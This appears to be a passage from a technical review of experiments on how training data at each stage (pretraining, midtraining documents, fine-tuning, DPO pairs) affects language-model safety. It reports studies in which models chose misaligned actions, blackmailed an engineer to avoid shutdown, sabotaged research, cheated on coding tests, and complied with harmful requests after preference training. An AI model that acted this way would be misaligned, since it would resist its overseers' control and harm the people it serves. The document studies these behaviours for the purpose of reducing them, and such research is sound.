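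This evidence is expensive because each version of the corpus needs its own pretraining run. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, estimate that a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 H100-hours, or $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. They trained each version only once. In the earlier example of noise between training runs, estimating the interaction precisely took 25 runs per cell. With two versions of the corpus, that would mean 50 complete runs, which would cost about $1.75 million.

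### Documents about what AI systems do

Pretraining corpora contain a great deal of writing about AI, including science fiction about rebellious machines and research on how AI systems might deceive people. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether such text makes an assistant more likely to behave that way. They trained four models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying the text about AI:

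- The unfiltered model had the ordinary corpus.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most text about AI, which came to about 9% of the pretraining documents and 8% of the midtraining documents. Random documents from the rest of the corpus took their place.
- The misalignment model had the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
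- The alignment model had the ordinary corpus plus the same share of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts as its developers would want.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to other situations.

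The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns use the article questions and differ in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.

| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
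|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

Before post-training, the alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misalignment documents added 6 points on the article questions and almost nothing on the textbook ones.

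Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions, but it is hard to tell which removed documents caused the drop. The blocklist removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It therefore removed a lot of technical and news writing along with the stories about hostile machines.

The alignment result may also be narrower than it appears. Each article question had about 2,800 alignment documents written for it. The textbook questions had none, but the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form, and both sets cover similar risks. Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on stories with admirable AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents written for the test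 situations, which suggests that closeness to the test mattered.

The midtraining data for all four models included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the format is less likely to explain the base models' scores. But choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The options are also easy to tell apart. When instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option 99% of the time. The alignment model may have learned which kind of option to pick without becoming less likely to deceive anyone in practice. Models of this size are too weak for a more realistic test.

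### The same post-training for every model

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the alignment model 9%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 31% and 7%. The pretraining documents therefore still affected the models' behavior after a fairly large amount of fine-tuning.

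We can use the earlier arithmetic to divide the credit for this improvement. The base models' prompts identified the model only as an AI, so the fairest comparison uses the plain AI-assistant prompt after post-training. The documents lowered the rate by about 36 points before post-training and 29 points after it. Post-training lowered the rate by about 4 points without the documents and raised it by 3 points with them. The Shapley split attributes about 32 points of the reduction to the documents and about 0.3 to post-training.

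Tice and colleagues wrote the pretraining documents to target these questions, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern other problems, such as toxic text and requests for dangerous help. They also left out reinforcement learning. Their results therefore don't show that pretraining matters a hundred times more than post-training for this kind of behavior. Other recipes reach similarly low rates without alignment documents in pretraining. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the finished 7B versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Those models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much improving post-training alone would help.

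The mismatch in subject matter may also explain why the alignment model became slightly worse. Its rate rose from 9% to 12% with the plain AI prompt, although it stayed at 9% with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training data did little to reinforce what the model had learned from the documents about deception and power-seeking. Millions of examples on other subjects could have weakened that effect, much as fine-tuning shrank the earlier shift in the one-parameter example. The wording of the questions also changed between the two tests, so the 3-point difference may need no other explanation.

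More puzzlingly, the misalignment model was the worst of the four base models, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did (21% versus 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behavior early in training can make that behavior easier to correct in post-training, an idea they take from an experiment on toxic text.

### Toxic text that helps only after a later intervention

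Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models for each mixture. They had each model continue several thousand prompts and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

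The table shows the scores on one of their two sets of prompts, before and after DPO.

| | Base model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No 4chan text | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text raised toxicity by about 8 points in the base model but lowered it by about 11 points after DPO, an interaction of −19.5 points. A developer who tested only base models would therefore remove the 4chan text, even though including some of it made the finished model less toxic. The effect also reversed on the other set of prompts, where toxicity scores after DPO were 29.7 without 4chan text and 13.0 with it.

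The toxic data also helped with two interventions that do not retrain the model: a prompt asking for respectful language, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Light steering lowered the toxicity score to 16.3 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text, but only to 36.3 for the model trained without any. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up roughly 10 to 15% of the data, depending on the intervention and the prompts, and toxicity began to rise again at higher proportions.

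Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so an intervention can't target it without affecting them. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct representation. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 4chan text, but only slightly on average, so a better representation may not explain the whole effect.

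The result also depends on the intervention. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text lowered the score only from 39.3 to 37.6, a difference that could easily be chance with two training runs per mixture. 4chan posts also differ from ordinary web pages in more than toxicity; for example, they are short and conversational. Li and colleagues did not add a comparable amount of text from a politer forum to test whether that style was what helped.

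### Adding the documents late in training

Tice and colleagues found that it matters when a model is trained on bad examples. The timing shouldn't matter much if bad examples always made bad behavior easier to correct. They trained more models with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, which is about the last 9% of base training, or only in a short stage of 1 billion tokens after base training. Both versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had them throughout. The post-training rates below are for the article questions with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt.

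| When the documents appeared | Misalignment documents, base model | Misalignment documents, post-trained | Alignment documents, base model | Alignment documents, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| After midtraining | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

Misalignment documents introduced late made both the base model and the final assistant worse. Only the model trained on them from the start ended up better than the baseline. This improvement may require more documents, or exposure to them while the model's basic concepts are still forming. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the amount and the timing together.

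Part of the improvement also came before post-training. This model's misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this early drop, and the idea that bad examples help post-training doesn't explain it.

The surprising comparison is also the one most exposed to chance differences between training runs. The late-insertion models started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so differences in pretraining can't explain why their results differ from that model's. The model with misalignment documents throughout came from a separate pretraining run with a different data order. Tice and colleagues' error margins describe variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across training runs. They cite other research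 in which training was fairly stable across random seeds, but safety behavior may be less stable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers gave the same post-training to base models that differed in the seed for their initial parameters and data order. Different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, worked on different models.

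A preference for one answer position could also account for some of the gap. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, but a model still chooses the misaligned action half the time on questions where it picks by position. A model that picks by position on a fifth of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on 30% of the rest will have an overall rate of 34%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, so its rate may overstate its tendency to choose misaligned actions. The evidence that early misalignment documents make an assistant safer will remain weak until someone repeats the pretraining.

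The results for the alignment documents are more consistent, with all three versions improving on the baseline. Adding them only in midtraining achieved about four fifths of the reduction from adding them throughout, with a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding them after midtraining did as well as adding them throughout with this prompt, but slightly worse with the others. The base model's low rate of 1% did not last. Late documents move the base model further because less training follows them, but post-training removes much of the extra gain.

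The web text supplied the language and general knowledge that made the documents usable, but the behavior needed no special data until the end of base training, which changes what it means to credit the behavior to pretraining. It also means a developer can add the documents to an existing base model. In *announcing geodesic research*, the group behind the study says it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining can be enough and lets it work with larger base models. Later tests of the idea, including OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and one by Arcadia Impact, also insert the documents between pretraining and post-training.

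### Whether more fine-tuning brings back the old behavior

Two models that behave similarly after post-training may still have learned different things, because post-training may have suppressed a tendency that returns when the model is trained on another task. To check for this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, with no safety data. The misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels and did not return to those of the base models.

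This was a weak test for most of the models. With the plain AI-assistant prompt, post-training had changed the rates of the unfiltered, filtered and alignment models by only a few points, so they had little suppressed behavior that could return. The misalignment model is a stronger test because post-training had lowered its rate by about 24 points. Most of that reduction persisted.

Other experiments have found that ordinary fine-tuning does reveal differences between base models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on standard web data with models trained on altered data. The researchers had rewritten harmful passages in the altered data to explain the risks, and had added refusals and moral lessons. The standard base model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on altered data. Instruction tuning that included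 safety examples brought both rates close to zero, so a test at that point would have suggested that the pretraining data no longer mattered. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, the standard model's rate rose sharply, while the other's rose only slightly.

The results of *Safety Pretraining* probably conflict with those of Tice and colleagues because the two studies' post-training covered different behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, the safety examples directly targeted compliance with harmful requests, which is what the test measured. They almost eliminated compliance in every model, so it could later rise substantially. Tice and colleagues' post-training hardly dealt with the choices in their test.

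The timing of safety data within pretraining can also affect how safe a model is after fine-tuning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of altered text and gave models only safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. All the models then received identical post-training, and the differences between them were clearest after further fine-tuning on math. With ordinary text generation, introducing the altered text after about 20% of pretraining gave the safest result. Models that started later also saw less altered text in total, but safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

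Preference optimization can also reveal such differences. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last stretch of pretraining text, using either web pages or safety-related documents, and then applied the same SFT and DPO recipe. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, DPO lowered safety scores by an average of 25.3 points after web pages and 10.5 points after safety-related documents. The two versions already differed after SFT, so this result is only supporting evidence, but the paper found the same pattern in more closely controlled experiments with OLMo models. A developer who compared the models just before DPO could therefore have missed much of the effect of the earlier data.

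Good pretraining data did not protect these models from every kind of later training. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Such narrow training can cause harmful behavior on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. All four models developed it, and no version of the pretraining corpus was consistently better than the others. The alignment documents changed the assistant's default behavior, but a small set of harmful examples could still change it again.

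### Knowledge that stays absent

Removing pretraining documents seems to have a more lasting effect on factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models did much worse on questions about the subject than a model trained on unfiltered data, but their general abilities were about the same.

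O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on specialist text of the kind they had removed. The filtered models' scores stayed low for far longer than those of models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the suppression in the other models. That text could not have taught the suppressed models the missing facts, so they must have retained them from pretraining, and the later fine-tuning only elicited them.

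This is strong evidence about where that knowledge came from, but it has limits. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice and completion questions and did not turn the models into chat assistants, so the experiment lacks the usual post-training stages. Filtering removed the model's stored knowledge of the subject but not its ability to understand a passage about it, so a filtered model could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Enough fine-tuning could presumably also teach the model the facts.

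The same strategy works less reliably for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, a model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful prompts 43.8% of the time after fine-tuning on math, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Adding rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0%. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn precise facts only from a small set of documents, but can acquire a tendency from many kinds of text because it doesn't require precise knowledge. Tice and colleagues found a partial exception, in which removing text about AI made a model choose fewer misaligned actions. After post-training with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, however, the difference was only 6 points, compared with about 24 from adding the alignment documents.

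## Experiments that insert documents between pretraining and post-training

Midtraining experiments can test whether the effects of earlier data survive later training, using much less compute than pretraining experiments. Since Tice and colleagues' documents still had an effect when added late, researchers can take one finished base model, train copies of it on different documents, and give every copy the same post-training. The document stage usually uses a few hundred million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or more for pretraining. Using one base model also rules out chance differences between pretraining runs.

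Researchers still have to run the later training stages to see how inserted documents affect the final model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), describes a model that NVIDIA midtrained on 500 billion tokens, mostly from software engineering. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the midtrained model solved 64.5% of tasks on one coding benchmark, against 60.7% without midtraining. But tests of the base models did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its parameters change, and add the same change to an assistant that has already been post-trained.

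Published results on safety-relevant behavior conflict. Some documents had large effects that lasted through later training, while a little fine-tuning reversed the effects of others.

### Stories about AI in a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, which include stories, news articles and lecture transcripts, on a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

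On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

This order mostly disappeared on seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to produce deceptive replies, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task and has opportunities to cheat or hide what it is doing. On these, the average scores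 of the three models did not differ significantly.

Both document-trained models did at least as well on every chat test as the third model, which was trained without the documents, and much better on two. The good and bad examples produced similar gains. If OpenAI had compared only aligned documents with no documents, it might have credited the gains to the good examples. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model. It did not train a model on neutral documents, so the gains could also come from some other feature of the synthetic text.

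OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It tested only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Documents that explain how Claude should behave

Two months later, Anthropic published much more positive results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Those models' safety training was almost entirely chats without tools, so it did not cover situations in which the model acts on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model instead followed expectations it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

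To change those expectations, they trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave accordingly. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. A large, carefully constructed mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to significantly reduce misbehavior in such scenarios, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

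To test whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a smaller Claude model on tasks that reward harmless behavior. Both versions had the same supervised fine-tuning, but only one had first trained on constitution documents. That version kept its advantage throughout reinforcement learning. Two other versions also trained on the documents but had better fine-tuning data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the documents.

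This is good evidence that the effect can survive reinforcement learning that encourages the same kind of behavior, but it doesn't show whether the effect survives training that encourages the opposite behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if the training tasks encourage it.

Fine-tuning data could also produce the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises users about ethical dilemmas. The model's average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. This shows that a developer can sometimes fix a behavior at a different stage from the one that caused it. Because the starting models differ, the result doesn't establish that conversations work better than documents.

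### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. In one experiment, the documents linked a preference for cream cheese either to pro-American values or to a concern for affordability. Each model was then fine-tuned to favor cream cheese, and it also adopted the value its documents had linked to that preference.

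Another experiment used documents about a model spec, a written account of how an assistant should behave, followed by fine-tuning on answers that comply with the spec. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the original results and its own tests of the released models. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in scenarios like the blackmail one.

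| Model | Original figures | Baines and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before this training | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning only | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, documents and fine-tuning | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, before this training | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning only | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, documents and fine-tuning | 7% | 11% |

The new tests confirm that the documents had a very large effect on Qwen2.5. The documents had little effect on Qwen3, because fine-tuning alone had already removed most of that model's misbehavior.

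The cheese result was less consistent when Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models. They also trained versions without the cheese examples to calculate the interaction between the two stages, as was done for the forum pages and the sympathetic conversations. Of the 12 interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been zero. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them, so the documents alone seem to have taught those models the value.

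### A dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues also built a test, called Dispatch, to find out how easily later data can undo the effect of documents. An AI clerk decides which trading crew to send on each voyage. A clerk with the Coin motive maximizes profit by sending the cheapest crew. A clerk that follows the Charter ignores price and rules out crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three runs that week. It then picks the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year, using three more rules to break ties. The world is invented, so a model can't have learned the Charter in pretraining, though it may have learned to prefer low prices.

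They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about Charter clerks, documents about Coin clerks, or unrelated text. They then gave all copies the same general instruction tuning and fine-tuned them on 8,192 dispatch decisions. In the ambiguous version of these examples, both motives always favor the same crew. They tested the models on voyages where the two motives favor different crews. The table shows how often each model chose the crew the Charter favors.

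| Dispatch examples in fine-tuning | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% | 19% |
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 164 favor Coin, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 164 favor the Charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favor the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

The rates without dispatch examples are low partly because many answers did not contain a readable choice. Among readable answers, the model trained on Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 45% of the time before the ambiguous examples and 91% after them. For the model trained on unrelated text, the rates were 37% and 38%. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence for the Charter, yet they increased its use by about 45 points more in the model that had seen the documents than in the other model. This is an unusually clear case of fine-tuning eliciting a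 behavior instead of teaching it.

The effect was also easy to reverse. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favored Coin, Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. Using about five times as many documents, for a total of a billion tokens about the Charter, raised this to only 17%. The 164 examples mattered more than their 2% share of the data suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well and could not teach the model which one to follow.

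After the conflicting examples, the documents still raised Charter choices by 8 points, from 5% to 13%, compared with 53 points after purely ambiguous examples. The conflicting examples therefore removed about 85% of the documents' effect measured in percentage points, but about 62% measured in log-odds. No effect remained in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, which followed the Charter 5% of the time with the documents and 10% without them.

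GLM-4.5-Air still endorsed the Charter in conversation. Its knowledge of the rules was about as good as before, and it recited them when asked how it would choose a crew. It also still claimed to prefer following rules to maximizing profit, so only asking the model about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Conflicting examples weakened the documents' effect less when Baines and colleagues repeated the model-spec experiment on Qwen2.5. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers violated the spec, misbehavior rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents lowered the rate by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 when no answers conflicted. A likely reason is that the other 98% of the answers supported the spec, whereas the ambiguous dispatch examples supported neither motive. With 20% conflicting answers, the model with documents misbehaved 67%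 of the time, as often as the original model but less often than the model without documents.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate every situation in post-training, and they hope documents will fill the gaps. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples that followed the Charter. In these examples, two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew never decided the outcome. The models learned the other five rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On voyages that depended on the remaining two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Baines and colleagues consider this weak generalization. The gain in GLM-4.5-Air is substantial for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, but 53% is too low for a developer who needs the model to follow them.

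Some of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that applied the two missing rules to particular crews with general descriptions of those rules, the gain shrank in both models. In another test, they removed the worked examples for every rule and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on ambiguous decisions. The full documents had raised its Charter choices from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised them only to 37%. A model that appears to apply a principle may therefore be partly imitating decisions it saw in the documents.

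Fine-tuning on some rules can also weaken others. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about Python 4, an invented programming language, trained models on them, and then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only four of the language's eight main rules. Before this fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four rules in 75% of problems designed to require them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, it applied them in 50%. Models that weren't trained on the documents almost never applied these rules, so the documents had clearly taught them. Fine-tuning partly suppressed them, perhaps because the example programs never used them.

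The documents' effect also depends on the post-training method. Baines and colleagues grafted the Charter documents' effect onto Gemma 4 26B, then trained it on the ambiguous dispatch task with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. When the model answered without written reasoning, the documents raised Charter choices by only 8 points, much less than after supervised fine-tuning, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew, so it had retained the information but no longer based its choice on it. One possible reason for the weaker effect is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which may already favor low prices.

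### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Kutasov and colleagues report their largest improvement on blackmail. That is also the only chat test on which OpenAI got better results from training on aligned documents than from training on either misaligned documents or no documents. OpenAI's overall conclusion is more negative because OpenAI averaged its results over many other behaviors.

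The documents also differed. OpenAI used scenarios in which an AI picks one of two actions, while Anthropic's documents explain the values behind such choices and often connect them to Claude. Connecting values to an AI may strengthen the documents' effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals. The model became more compassionate when the documents presented compassion as a trait of AI assistants than when they didn't mention AI.

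Even when documents change a model's behavior, later training can weaken the effect. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on about 3,000 documents and another on a similar number of question-and-answer examples. The document-trained model scored 77% on their test of compassion toward animals, and the other scored 40%. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, both scored about 52%. They started from an instruction-tuned model, so this is only indirect evidence about documents inserted before post-training.

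How well post-training covers a behavior explains more of the pattern. The documents matter most when post-training doesn't settle how the model should behave, as with the ambiguous dispatch examples and, apparently, Anthropic's chat data in the case of blackmail. They hardly matter when fine-tuning demonstrates the behavior directly, as it did when every dispatch example followed the Charter. But coverage can't explain OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's post-training contained no safety data, which should have increased the documents' effect. That result could be due to the style of the documents, the long training on reasoning tasks, or both, and none of these experiments varied the two separately.

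The model's existing associations with a behavior may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3.3 70B to cheat on coding tests, which also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. They tried to prevent this wider misbehavior by first training the model on 56,000 documents that present such cheating as acceptable. The model came to endorse that view, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Another model was trained on documents linking cheating to consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter, and it gave consequentialist reasons much more often after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This fits the cream cheese experiment, in which the links were new.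 It fits Dispatch less well, because the link between AI clerks and the Charter was also new, yet 164 examples were enough to override it. Jose and Stastny trained on the documents after instruction tuning, so the order of stages differs from ordinary midtraining.

Results can vary with model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to limit what a 120-billion-parameter model learned from harmful fine-tuning data, but the method did not work reliably on 30- and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

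The order of the training stages also has a large effect. Cho, Tice and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about a constitution. They reported that it never committed blackmail before supervised fine-tuning, while a control model without the documents did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues retested the models after supervised fine-tuning and measured rates of 31.5% for the midtrained model and 37% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 samples per model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. Post-training had increased blackmail in both models and removed much of the documents' benefit. But when Nutter and colleagues added the parameter changes from the documents to the control model after supervised fine-tuning, it committed blackmail only 1.2% of the time. The changes could therefore still prevent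 blackmail in a fine-tuned model, as long as no further training followed.

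## Experiments that remove fine-tuning or preference data and retrain

The document experiments kept post-training the same and changed the training before it. Researchers can also keep an earlier checkpoint and change the data used after it. They score each fine-tuning example or preference pair by how much it seems to promote a behavior, delete the highest-scoring ones, and repeat that training stage from the checkpoint before it. Then they measure how often the new model shows the behavior. They don't have to repeat pretraining, so they have enough compute to compare many versions of the data.

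A model retrained without the chosen examples should be compared with one retrained after deleting the same number of random examples. Deleting any examples reduces the amount of fine-tuning, which may weaken every behavior that fine-tuning produces. Only the drop in a behavior beyond that caused by random deletion is evidence about the chosen examples. In terms of the four-way table, this difference reflects the leave-one-out credit of the chosen examples, with all of pretraining in place.

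### Preference pairs that weakened refusal

Preference data clearly made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with harmful requests that include formatting instructions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) compared the model's checkpoints before and after DPO. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request added "no more than 50 words", the pre-DPO checkpoint still refused in all 100 attempts, but the post-DPO checkpoint complied in 95. Compliance also rose sharply across 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real chatbot conversations. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

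To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads each token. Let h(answer) be the average activation at one layer while the checkpoint from before DPO reads an answer. They calculated

- b = the average of h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO), over 150 requests that only the later checkpoint answered
- d = h(accepted answer) − h(rejected answer), for one preference pair
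- score of the pair = b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖).

The subtraction cancels much of what the two answers share, such as their topic. The vector b then mostly represents the change from refusing to complying, and d represents the change that the pair rewards. The score is the cosine of the angle between b and d, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The top pair scored 0.59. Its prompt asked for a comic trading card showing a real football player in a crude scene, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one declined. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was the accepted answer, so the dataset rewarded compliance in some pairs and refusal in others.

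Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated DPO each time.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The first figure is the best estimate of what the pairs contributed. Swapping the answers also gives the model thousands of new examples in which refusing is correct, which could reduce compliance even if the original pairs had not caused it. The third change probably removed far more data than the first, which deleted 8% of pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and if they contributed equally, at least one of any four would appear in about 37% of pairs. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ways of choosing the four models,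 which each gave a different set, and 84% appears to be the best result.

The way the dataset was built may explain the odd role of formatting instructions. Several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded one became the accepted answer. A refusal can't follow an instruction about length or tone, so a grader that rewards following instructions might prefer an answer that complies. But the evidence for this is thin. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs by how much more toxic a language model judged the accepted answer to be than the rejected one, and adding instruction-following to that ranking did not improve it.

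Of the three rankings, the activation score was the most effective for deleting 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better for the smallest deletion. Once b was available, the activation score cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for the language-model judge.

When Xiao and Aranguri added b to the earlier checkpoint's activations, the model began to comply with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly ever complied with those that didn't. The model could therefore already write harmful messages before DPO, and DPO changed when it did so. A developer can still fix the preference data to restore refusal, even though the ability came from an earlier stage.

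In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on public preference data made four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, in addition to OLMo 2, more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Seven habits of a small Olmo 3 assistant

Rosser and Lee expected deletion to work similarly for habits that appear after supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Dolci Think SFT data. To save compute, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter.

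They chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

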